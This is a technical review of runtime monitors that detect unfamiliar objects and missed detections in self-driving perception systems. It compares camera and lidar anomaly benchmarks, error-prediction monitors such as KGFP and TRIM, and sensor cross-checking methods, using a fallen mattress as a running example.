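VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), a 2022 method for object detectors, needs no outlier images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each category's feature vectors, samples artificial vectors from the low-probability edge of that distribution, and trains the detector to tell them apart from real objects. The artificial vectors lie close to known categories, so they may poorly represent objects that look unlike any known category.

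Open-world detection also adds new categories over time. The 2021 paper *Towards Open World Object Detection* uses image regions that look like objects but match no labelled box to train an "unknown" category. People then label some of the unknowns, and the detector learns them as new categories. Chan and colleagues tried a version for segmentation that estimates how often each kind of anomaly occurs and learns the frequent ones without human labels. This helps a fleet that keeps encountering the same new kind of scooter, but it does little the first time a car encounters an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress.

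Outlier training improved results on real roads. Laskar and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on ISSU, their collection of Indian street scenes. Adding outlier data to the training raised the average precision of RbA, a mask-based method, from 43% to 56% on still images and from 16% to 25% on video frames. Two other mask-based methods improved by 1 to 10 percentage points across both sets.

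A network may still learn to reject only things that resemble its outlier examples. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that open-set methods often rely on unknown objects being present in the unlabelled parts of training images, and that two such methods did poorly in earlier tests on road anomalies. They also found that current methods react strongly to objects that were present but ignored in training. This casts doubt on a common test for lidar monitors that treats two leftover categories of the SemanticKITTI dataset as unfamiliar. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both use this test. If those objects stay in the training scans without labels, the test is easier than detecting truly new objects on a road.

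### Boxes around a detector's features

Box Abstraction Monitors apply the activation-range check to each object the detector reports, using the feature vector from one of the network's last layers.

The experiments use several small boxes for each category instead of one large one. Suppose a category's training vectors cluster around (1, 1) and (5, 5). A single box covering both clusters would also accept (1, 5), a combination that never occurred in training, while a separate small box around each cluster would reject it.

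Wu and colleagues tested the method on Faster R-CNN detectors with the KITTI and BDD100K driving datasets. Schotschneider and colleagues describe its performance as strong. The monitor suits existing products because developers don't have to retrain the detector. It only checks objects that the detector has found, so it cannot catch one that the detector missed, such as a mattress.

A simpler related method measures the straight-line distance between a new image's features and those of the training data. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, tested this on a YOLOv5 detector in the CARLA driving simulator, but not on real roads. Detection quality fell as the distance grew, and the method clearly distinguished unrelated pictures of animals. However,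 these pictures are much easier to flag than an animal standing in a simulated street, because they differ from the street scenes in almost every way.

### From Lost and Found to SegmentMeIfYouCan

Pinggera and colleagues released the Lost and Found dataset in 2016 for research on small road hazards. The obstacles cover about 0.1% of the pixels in its test images.

*Fishyscapes* (2019) turned this kind of data into a public benchmark for segmentation networks. One part, called Static, consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them. The other consists of Lost and Found images with additional labels. The organisers hide most of the images so that developers can't tune their methods on them. For Static, they publish 30 labelled images and hide 1,000, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025).

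*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) split the problem into two tracks. The anomaly track covers any object from an unseen category, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track covers anything lying on the road, whether or not its category is known, and scores only the road area. The objects to be detected fill almost 14% of all pixels in the anomaly track, which includes large animals and unusual vehicles, but only 0.12% in the obstacle track, or about 0.3% of the scored pixels. Random scoring would therefore have an average precision of about 14% in the anomaly track and 0.3% in the obstacle track.

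SegmentMeIfYouCan also introduced an object-level measure. It treats each connected region of unfamiliar pixels as an object and checks how well the flagged regions overlap it. If TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of false regions:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The published score averages F1 over several overlap requirements, from loose to strict. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) added labels that separate individual objects, so two boxes side by side count as two objects.

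### The best scores

Laskar and colleagues collected the best published result for each measure on each benchmark as of early 2025. Values in the same row may come from different methods. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, not the share of unfamiliar pixels missed.

| Benchmark | Average precision | FPR95 | Object-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 89.2% | 0.6% | 61.7% |
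| Fishyscapes Static | 96.8% | 0.3% | not given |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 74.8% | 1.3% | not given |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.1% | 0.1% | 75.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 94.5% | 4.1% | 60.9% |
| ISSU still images, obstacles | 95.8% | 1.2% | 41.5% |
| ISSU still images, anomalies | 79.2% | 3.0% | 27.7% |
| ISSU video frames, obstacles | 83.1% | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| ISSU video frames, anomalies | 45.2% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

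Results from 2026 are similar on the older benchmarks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, almost the same as the earlier best. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, it reports 92.8%, with an FPR95 of 2.9%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, up from 46.0% for the method it builds on. Scores on validation images and hidden test images can differ, so small differences between papers mean little.

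Even the lowest FPR95 in the table can leave enough false pixels to resemble an obstacle. The road makes up about 39% of a typical image in the obstacle track, so in a two-megapixel image, 0.1% of the road pixels is about 800, nearly as many as the mattress covers at 50 metres. Software can remove false pixels that are scattered, but if they form one patch, the planner gets a false obstacle.

The same method can score much lower on one benchmark than on another. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reports an F1 of 69.8% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track for Mask2Anomaly, which Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unmasking Anomalies*. When Laskar and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on Cityscapes and tested it on obstacles in ISSU, it scored 24.5% on still images and 12.4% on video frames.

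Part of the drop comes from the change of country. The best average precision on ISSU's still-image anomalies falls from 79% for networks trained on Indian streets to 56% for those trained on Cityscapes. Every method trained on Cityscapes had to flag more than half of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For obstacles on the road surface, the best average precision drops only from 96% to 92%. Laskar and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to roads looking much the same in both places, while the buildings, signs and traffic around them differ.

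Their curves of recall against false positive rate also help explain why the FPR95 of mask-based methods is so poor after a change of country. Two of these methods find about 80% of unfamiliar pixels while flagging at most 15% of ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold further finds almost no more unfamiliar pixels until most of the image is flagged, probably because masks for known categories completely cover the remaining objects, which then score as low as ordinary road. A developer could run such a monitor at 80% recall, but at 95% it would flag too much of the image to be usable.

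### Small objects and object counts

Laskar and colleagues also sorted the ISSU objects by size. These are three methods' F1 scores on the still images. PixOOD scores individual pixels using DINOv2 features, while RbA and UNO are mask-based and trained with outlier data.

| Object size | PixOOD | RbA | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 22.4% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Small | 43.6% | 32.7% | 51.1% |
| Large | 51.2% | 71.4% | 77.8% |
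| Largest | 20.3% | 69.9% | 68.3% |

All three methods do badly on the smallest objects. PixOOD beats RbA on the two smaller sizes but fails on very large objects, where a mask can cover the whole object at once. Running a pixel-based and a mask-based monitor together might cover more sizes, but it would also combine their false alarms.

Metrics that count pixels can hide failures on objects that look small in the image. Suppose a test set shows the same mattress twice, covering 24,000 pixels at 10 metres and 960 pixels at 50 metres. A monitor that detects only the nearer one finds 96% of the unfamiliar pixels. That exceeds the 95% detection rate at which FPR95 is measured, even though the monitor missed the mattress that the car still had time to avoid.

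Laskar and colleagues found that pixel-level average precision and object-level F1 are strongly correlated across methods on ISSU, with an R² of about 0.85, and suggest that this is because the dataset contains objects of many sizes. Average precision is therefore a reasonable first filter, but a method that scores higher on it can still be worse at finding separate objects. On ISSU's still-image obstacles, after training on Cityscapes, PixOOD has an average precision of 92% and an F1 of 28%, while UNO has 66% and 38%.

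### Objects the models have already seen

Most of the best camera methods start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. PixOOD uses DINOv2, and UNO uses a network trained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 categories. These collections, like Grounding DINO's training data, may cover the test objects, since they almost certainly include chairs, dogs and cardboard boxes.

The need to anticipate unfamiliar objects is more obvious in methods that use text prompts. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* compares image regions with written descriptions using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It reaches 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found only when it includes prompts for unfamiliar objects. A developer can write prompts for boxes and tyres, but a monitor is supposed to detect objects that nobody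 anticipated.

This arguably doesn't matter much, since most debris consists of ordinary things. A car that avoids a mattress because its model was trained on photographs of mattresses is still safer. The benchmark score is therefore a fair estimate of performance on common debris but overstates performance on objects that are rare in photographs, such as a broken machine part or a load of loose insulation.

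Dataset designers can control only some of this overlap. Nekrasov and colleagues checked two driving datasets for miscellaneous objects and chose test objects that appeared in neither. Nobody can do the same check by hand for hundreds of millions of web images. A better control would be to build strange shapes for the test and compare results on them with results on ordinary debris of the same size.

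### Lidar benchmarks

Two recent datasets provide lidar data for testing monitors. STU contains 70 driving sequences with unfamiliar objects, 68 of them staged on quiet roads with buckets, chairs, surfboards and similar items. DriveOSS has 12,661 frames from 52 scenes recorded in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow, and at night. Both also include camera images.

| Dataset and method | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
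|---|---|---|---|
| STU, three networks combined | 0.87 | 5.2% | 58% |
| STU, top logit | 0.85 | 1.0% | 81% |
| STU, RbA | 0.66 | 0.8% | 100% |
| DriveOSS, LIDO | 0.92 | 4.4% | 33% |
| DriveOSS, top logit | 0.76 | 10.4% | 98% |
| DriveOSS, RbA | 0.68 | 12.6% | 100% |

The top-logit and RbA rows use the same type of segmentation network, Mask4Former, on both datasets. LIDO is a lidar method from 2026 that scores points by their internal features.

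Average precision is far lower than on camera benchmarks, partly because unfamiliar points are rare. An STU scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unfamiliar objects. DriveOSS averages about 300 unfamiliar points per test frame, which probably explains much of its higher average precision with the same scores. Rarity does not affect FPR95, so it cannot explain the values of 100%. As with the camera methods, the network seems to assign some unfamiliar objects to known categories with full confidence.

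At the object level on STU, the three combined networks found 17% of the objects and the top-logit score found 26%. An object counted as found only if the flagged points overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. The published recall and recognition scores imply that the combined networks produced about 12 false objects for every correct one, and the top-logit score about 89. Neither rate would be acceptable in a car, although both methods are adapted from older camera methods and presented as baselines. The combined networks also need three times the computation.

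Results vary between parts of the same dataset. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists an FPR95 of 37% for the combined networks on STU's validation sequences and 58% on its test sequences.

DriveOSS includes a test that is closer to real use. Yan and colleagues chose each method's threshold on one set of scenes, kept it fixed for another set recorded elsewhere, and measured how well the system labelled both known and unknown objects. LIDO did best. Its mean IoU on known categories fell from 41% to 23% when the unknown label was added, because the monitor rejected many points that the network had labelled correctly. Its IoU for unknown objects was 1.07%. At roughly 95% recall, this means only about one in 93 flagged points belonged to an unknown object.

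Adding cameras did not reliably help. Camera images raised one network's mean IoU by 13 percentage points in the familiar scenes but lowered it by almost 3 in the scenes with unknown objects. Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make the network more sensitive to changes in appearance. The camera and lidar networks in this test processed single frames, so they could not use the fact that a real object stays in place as the car approaches.

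### Distance, darkness and wet roads

Lidar points spread apart with distance. The DriveOSS sensor has 128 beams over 45 degrees, or one about every 0.35 degrees. If the horizontal spacing is the same, the front of a mattress 2 metres wide and 0.3 metres high gets roughly this many points per scan:

| Distance | Gap between beams | Points on the mattress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 cm | 160 |
| 20 m | 12 cm | 40 |
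| 50 m | 31 cm | 6 |
| 100 m | 62 cm | 2 |

STU scores only objects that have at least five points and are within 50 metres of the car, although its labels extend to 150 metres. The distance limit is reasonable because SemanticKITTI, which supplies much of the training data, has labels only up to 50 metres. However, the published results therefore exclude the distances at which a car on a motorway has to start braking.

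The datasets provide less evidence on darkness and rain than their descriptions suggest. The DriveOSS test set of 3,759 frames includes 357 at night, 618 in rain and 352 in snow. The main scores pool all the points, and 77% of the unfamiliar points come from clear-weather scenes, under 4% from night scenes and under 6% from rainy ones. A monitor could miss every unfamiliar object at night and still reach 95% recall overall. In ISSU, 13% of the still test images and 24% of the labelled video frames are dark.

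Darkness should affect cameras more than lidar, which provides its own light. A wet road is difficult for both, because reflections can look like objects in a camera image, and the wet surface can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor and leave a gap in the scan. A useful experiment would leave the same objects in place on the same road, record them in dry conditions, in wet conditions and at night, and report a detection rate for each.

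### Detecting anything that takes up space

A mattress blocks the lane even if the network has no category for it, so category-free detection identifies only which parts of space are filled.

The classic method is lidar clustering. Software estimates the ground surface, removes the points on it, and groups the remaining points that lie close together. Each group above a minimum size counts as an obstacle. The method needs no training examples, so it cannot make an overconfident classification. Ground removal is the weak step, because software that discards everything up to 20 centimetres above the estimated surface to allow for bumps also discards a plank 15 centimetres high. Nekrasov and colleagues note that ground removal is sensitive to such settings, gives noisy results, and misses many smaller objects.

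An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts whether each is filled. It can work from cameras alone, but developers usually train it with lidar scans collected over a drive. The scans show where surfaces are, so the network learns something from a fallen ladder in the training data even if nobody labelled it.

The network still learns from examples, so it may not mark any cubes as filled for an object that looks like a patch or a shadow. Cube size also matters because a 30-centimetre mattress fits inside the lowest layer of 40-centimetre cubes. That layer may also contain the road surface, so the network has to distinguish cubes containing only road from those containing both road and mattress.

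The main safety advantage of category-free detection is that it gives the planner an object's position and size without waiting for a label. It can also find objects that the detector missed. The low scores on STU and DriveOSS are not direct evidence against it, because those tests require the monitor to separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, which is unnecessary if the car stops for both.

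However, many harmless things also take up space. Spray behind a lorry, steam from a manhole and falling snow all reflect laser light and can form dense clusters. An empty plastic bag blowing across the road is a real object with a clear outline, and its shape does not indicate that it weighs only a few grams. A car that brakes hard for such things can cause a rear-end collision.

Several filters can reduce these false obstacles, but each can delay or suppress the alarm for a real one. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive scans at ten scans a second removes brief puffs of spray but delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds. Radar passes through spray and steam, but foam and cardboard reflect little of it, so requiring radar confirmation could filter out a real mattress. A classifier can learn to recognise plastic bags, but one that has seen many bags and no mattresses may label a pale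 mattress as a bag.

Current benchmarks show little about how often false obstacles would occur. The DriveOSS annotators marked noisy lidar returns as unlabelled, and the scoring excludes them. A monitor that raised an alarm at every cloud of spray in the rainy scenes would lose no points, provided the annotators had marked the spray as noise. The rules also count full garbage bags, foam blocks and cardboard boxes near the road as hazards, regardless of weight. Yan and colleagues plan to add an occupancy task, which would allow direct comparison with the other methods. The task would have to score spray, steam and blowing bags as empty road to measure false obstacles as well.

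## Experiments on missed detections

A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes can still miss an object that the detector did not report, which is the failure that matters most for planning. Some researchers therefore train monitors to predict the perception system's errors. Others compare the system's output with a second source, such as another sensor.

### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues define out-of-model-scope detection by comparing the network's answer for an input, *f(x)*, with the correct answer, *Ω(x)*. The network's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

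D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input in its network's scope and rejects all others. Each network has its own scope, so retraining the network changes what the monitor should reject.

This definition avoids an arbitrary choice of the brightness at which a photograph becomes out-of-distribution, because each of the network's answers is either right or wrong. In the brightness experiment, the network labelled 80% of images correctly at twice the original brightness, 55% at three times and 38% at four times, with no clear cutoff.

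Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors over 54 combinations of network and test set, and found that the monitors ranked differently when graded on detecting the network's errors than when graded on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, the original activation-range monitor, caught the largest share of errors but stood out less when graded on unfamiliarity. A developer who chooses a monitor from an out-of-distribution (OOD) leaderboard may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

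The team also improved an activation-range monitor by leaving out training images that the network mislabels when building the monitor. These images tend to have unusual features, which stretch the boxes that the monitor learns. Excluding them raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, uses the same target.

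The main objection to training a monitor on a detector's past errors is that developers can record errors only on inputs that somebody has collected and labelled. The monitor may learn that the detector often misses people in crowds, but if the labelled data contains no mattresses, it gets no examples of the errors a mattress causes, and those errors may look nothing like the recorded ones.

The monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared learn what normal training data looks like and flag departures from it. They don't learn from errors, so grading them on errors changes their scores but not what they measure. For objects from new categories, departures and errors coincide, because a classifier with no label for a mattress cannot label one correctly. The disagreement therefore matters most for familiar objects and for changes in conditions such as light and weather.

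### Two tests on a landing system

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues provides evidence for both sides. They sort monitors by the data that each one uses:

- An ODD monitor checks the stated operating conditions, often with other sensors such as satellite positioning.
- An OOD monitor examines only the input, for example the brightness of the image.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor uses something that the network computed, such as internal features, confidence, or the consistency of its answers over time.

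Under this scheme, many methods known as OOD detectors, including the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, are out-of-model-scope monitors when they use values computed by the perception network. Dario and colleagues argue that an unusual value inside the network can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies the term "out-of-model-scope" only to inputs that don't activate the features behind a prediction.

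The next table shows how the monitors did on the ordinary test images, about 20% of which produced an error. The first two columns of figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (flight path) | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope (activation boxes) | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
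| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 20.3% | 27% |

On ordinary images, the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better at finding errors than random rejection, which would be justified about 20% of the time. The activation boxes did clearly better. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument.

The team then corrupted the same images with noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, and the order reversed.

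| Corruption | Images with an error | Errors caught by image statistics | Errors caught by activation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% |
| Heavy brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 20.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% |

The image-statistics monitor caught every error under heavy noise and brightness corruption because it rejected every image, including the 18% and 40%, respectively, that the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because such corruption is rare. Both monitors missed frosted blur, probably because it barely changes the four statistics that the image-statistics monitor measures.

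Dario and colleagues say the activation boxes are weak because they depend on the network, which the corruption also disturbs. A monitor that checks only reported boxes also can't catch runways for which the detector reports no box. On the ordinary images, the detector's precision of 87% and recall of 78% imply that nearly half of the runways it missed had no box at all, not even a badly placed one.

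These results support using a simple input monitor to reject spoiled images before an out-of-model-scope monitor checks the rest. They don't directly show whether a monitor can learn from past errors, because the activation boxes were built only from correct detections.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor called KGFP on a detector's actual mistakes. KGFP predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used fast object detector, has missed a person anywhere in an image.

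The team first ran YOLOv8 on photographs with labelled people and kept the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. They marked an image unsafe if any labelled person had no matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5. An image was therefore unsafe whether the detector missed one person in a crowd of twenty or the only pedestrian on an empty street. Objects in other categories didn't affect the label.

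KGFP compares two descriptions of the same image, each 64 numbers long. The first, *e_pr*, comes from YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects. The monitor combines the scales, divides the result into patches, and passes it through attention layers, where each patch can use information from the other patches and from DINO's 768-number summary of the image. An encoder then reduces the result to *e_pr*. A separate encoder reduces DINO's summary to the second description, *e_wk*. Training changes only the added layers, not YOLOv8 or DINO.

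The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors:

s = (e_pr · e_wk) / (‖e_pr‖ ‖e_wk‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Training raises the score for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. KGFP accepts an image if its score exceeds 0.843, which means the angle between the vectors is less than about 32 degrees.

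Two random vectors of 64 numbers each are almost always nearly perpendicular, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect meaningless input to be rejected by default. However, a trained encoder does not necessarily produce a random vector for an unfamiliar image. It may map the image to the same region as a safe one.

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The team used 90% of 64,115 images for training and the other 10% to set the threshold, and tested the monitor on 2,693 separate images.

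In the paper, "5% FPR" means that the gate wrongly rejects 5% of the safe images, not 5% of all images, in the set used to choose the threshold. The team applied the same threshold to every test set without checking that the rate was still 5%. The rate may differ even on ordinary COCO test images, because YOLOv8 was trained on the images used to set the threshold and probably handles them better than new ones.

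YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full set of test images and 84.5% of those in the images that the gate accepted. The gate raises the figure by removing images in which YOLOv8 did badly, without helping it find more people.

Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of images the gate rejected, which a risk-coverage curve would have shown. Their recall figures do set a minimum for the share of people in rejected images. If *a* is the share of all people who appear in accepted images, the people detected there cannot outnumber all the people detected:

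0.845a ≤ 0.643, so a ≤ 0.76

At least 24% of the people were therefore in rejected images, which is the share if YOLOv8 missed every one of them. If it found half of them, the share would be 59%. The share of images rejected could be lower, because crowded images contain many people and are more likely to include a miss. Still, a machine that stopped for each rejected image could stop far more often than a reader would expect from the 5% figure.

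Most of the gain comes from training on labelled errors and combining the two sets of features. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, two measures of novelty applied to YOLOv8's features without error labels, reached only 65.1% and 65.5%, hardly better than no gate at catching missed people in ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on the error labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. Replacing KGFP's cosine score with an ordinary classifier on both sets of features gave 83.7%, so the cosine score adds less than one percentage point. None of the comparisons includes a classifier trained on YOLOv8's features alone, so DINO's contribution remains unclear.

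The gain was much smaller when the style of the images changed. The table gives the share of people found among accepted images.

| Image style | No gate | Nearest neighbour | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow or fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade figures | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
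| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six changed styles | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

In the changed styles, YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results contradict this.

KGFP's score still helped separate safe from unsafe images, with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.80 on average in the changed styles. Much of the problem is the fixed threshold, which let through too many unsafe images. A stricter threshold would help, but choosing one requires labelled images from the new conditions, and a car that has just entered those conditions has none. This strongly supports the objection that past errors are a poor guide to new ones.

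Bad weather is a more relevant test for a road vehicle than cartoons and tattoos, which are extreme cases. In bad weather, the gate reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6%, a relative reduction of 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs.

### Missed objects in lidar scans

Related monitors look for signs of missed objects in a lidar detector's activations. Earlier monitors for camera detectors often predicted mean average precision, a summary of detection quality across all categories. *LFA* (2026) points out that this averaging can hide individual missed objects. For example, a frame can receive a good score when the detector finds the only pedestrian and most of the cars, even if a missed car is directly ahead.

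*Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) trained a second network to predict whether a lidar detector had missed at least one labelled object in a frame. The network used activations from different layers of the detector. The experiments covered two detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, on the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets.

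Activations from earlier layers improved error detection but needed more computation. In a previous paper, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz et al. processed a camera detector's activations before giving them to the monitor, which cut the share of missed errors by 14% on the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. This processing has little effect on lidar because fewer than 1% of the values in the final activation map are above zero. Earlier layers may work better because they still contain traces of a small group of points that later layers treat as background.

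*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) adds information from previous frames. Its monitor reduces each channel of CenterPoint's activations to five numbers: the average, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these numbers from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds and predicts whether CenterPoint has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A road user counts as missed if no predicted box of the right category is centred within 3 metres of its centre.

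Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. Combining an early and a middle layer worked best, and adding a later layer lowered AUROC to 0.692. The table shows the best version's results at several thresholds. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the number of error frames in the test set (918 of 6,019).

| Error frames caught | Good frames wrongly flagged | Alarms that were justified |
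|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At high detection rates, the monitor is only slightly better than raising an alarm on every frame, which would be justified 15% of the time. At an 80% detection rate, it flags half of all good frames, or about one false alarm a second at the dataset's two labelled frames a second. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. The final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, excluding the time needed to extract and summarise the activations.

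A version of the monitor that used all three layers also predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead, with an AUROC of 0.687. This result is less impressive than it sounds because an object that the detector misses now may still be missed 1.5 seconds later, and Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that such persistent errors may contribute to it.

Both TRIM and KGFP could be detecting busy scenes rather than missed objects, since a frame with twenty objects offers more chances for a miss than a frame with one. In the TRIM experiment, the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance at identifying frames with errors (AUROC 0.436), and Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because those frames contain more objects. Neither study compares its monitor with a simple count of detected objects, so it's hard to know how well either monitor would detect a single missed pedestrian on a quiet road.

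One study labels only people and the other labels only eight kinds of road user, so neither counts a missed mattress as an error. The monitors might react to unfamiliar debris, but these experiments don't test whether they do.

### Comparing two sources

Comparing a camera system's output with a second source, such as lidar, can reveal missed detections without training on examples of them. If the lidar reports an object in the lane and the camera system doesn't, at least one of them is wrong.

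Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built such a check for a model car at one-eighth scale. A stereo camera and a depth-sensing lidar camera each fed an object detector. The monitor worked in four steps:

1. It calculated a region of interest around the car from its speed, steering angle, size and braking ability.
2. It discarded objects outside this region, as well as detections that were too old.
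3. It compared each remaining object in one list with those in the other by category, distance, width and height.
4. It reported an inconsistency if an object had no match within set limits.

The team tested the monitor in three scenes in which neither the car nor the objects moved. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy inside the region, the monitor correctly reported an inconsistency. It ignored the same disagreement when the dummy stood outside the region, and it reported consistency when both sensors detected a traffic light. The logic worked as designed in all three scenes, but three scenes are too few to estimate a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

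The monitor can also miss unfamiliar objects, because both channels use YOLO Nano, a detector with a fixed list of categories, and the monitor treats two empty detection lists as consistent. If neither detector recognises a mattress, both lists are empty and the monitor shows a green light. Replacing one detector with category-free lidar clustering would make this less likely, but would cause more alarms for spray and plastic bags.

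Radar can serve as the second source too. It works in darkness and most fog, and it measures speed directly. But its resolution is low, so software may have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign beside the road.

Other checks compare a detector's output over time. *Failing to Learn* (2017) looked for missed objects without human labels by checking a detector against a tracker that follows objects between frames and between a pair of cameras. If the detector reports a pedestrian in frames 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, it probably missed them in frame 6. This method can catch objects that the detector reports in some frames and misses in others, but not a mattress that it never reports, because the tracker has nothing to follow.

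Vehicles can also compare their outputs by radio. A car 300 metres ahead could warn of a mattress 10 seconds before a following car reaches it at 30 metres a second, even if a lorry blocks the view. The cars must agree on where they are, since a position error of two metres could put the mattress partly in the wrong lane. Their perception systems also need to fail in different ways. If a hundred cars run the same network and none reports the mattress, that is little better evidence of a clear road than one car's output. A record of drivers swerving at the same spot would be more useful, because it doesn't depend on the network.

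### Finding the module that failed

When two sources disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which is finding that a fault exists, from fault identification, which is finding where it is. The difference affects the response, because a car can briefly ignore a faulty camera detector if the lidar is known to be working.

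The method represents the perception system as a diagnostic graph. The graph contains the system's modules, such as a camera detector, a lidar detector and the software that fuses their results, and the outputs of each module. Tests connect these parts, for example by checking whether two lists of obstacles match. The simplest algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results.

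Suppose a car compares its camera, lidar and radar in pairs, and the camera disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. A single fault in the camera would explain these results, whereas the alternative requires faults in both the lidar and the radar, so the algorithm identifies the camera as faulty. Other versions use probabilities for each fault and test result, or train a graph neural network to recognise patterns of failure. The graph can also link outputs from different moments.

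Antonante and colleagues tested the method on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Some of their algorithms were more accurate than common alternatives, and the monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds. In realistic simulated scenarios, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before a collision. The method doesn't need access to each module's internals, so it could work with parts from several suppliers. But a simulator can only reproduce the failures its developers put into it, and real sensors may fail together in ways nobody has modelled.

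The smallest set of faults that explains the test results can be wrong when several modules make the same mistake. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) identifies the central difficulty as units giving incorrect results that are consistent with each other. In its example with five units, two different sets of faults produce identical test results.

The same thing can happen with a mattress. If the camera and lidar detectors both lack a suitable category for it, both report a clear lane, while the radar picks up an echo from the mattress's springs. The algorithm then identifies the radar as faulty even though it was the only source that was right, so adding sources helps only if they don't share the same errors.

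### Are cameras enough?

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs more than cameras. Tesla removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis also carry lidar and radar.

Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive mainly by sight, and that signs, signals and lane markings are designed for eyes. Cameras are cheap and capture far more detail than lidar. In the earlier example, the mattress at 50 metres covers 960 pixels but receives only about six lidar points. A second sensor also creates disagreements that the software must resolve. If the radar registers an object near a bridge and the camera shows an empty road, the software can brake unnecessarily or discard the radar reading. If it usually discards such readings, the radar adds cost but little safety.

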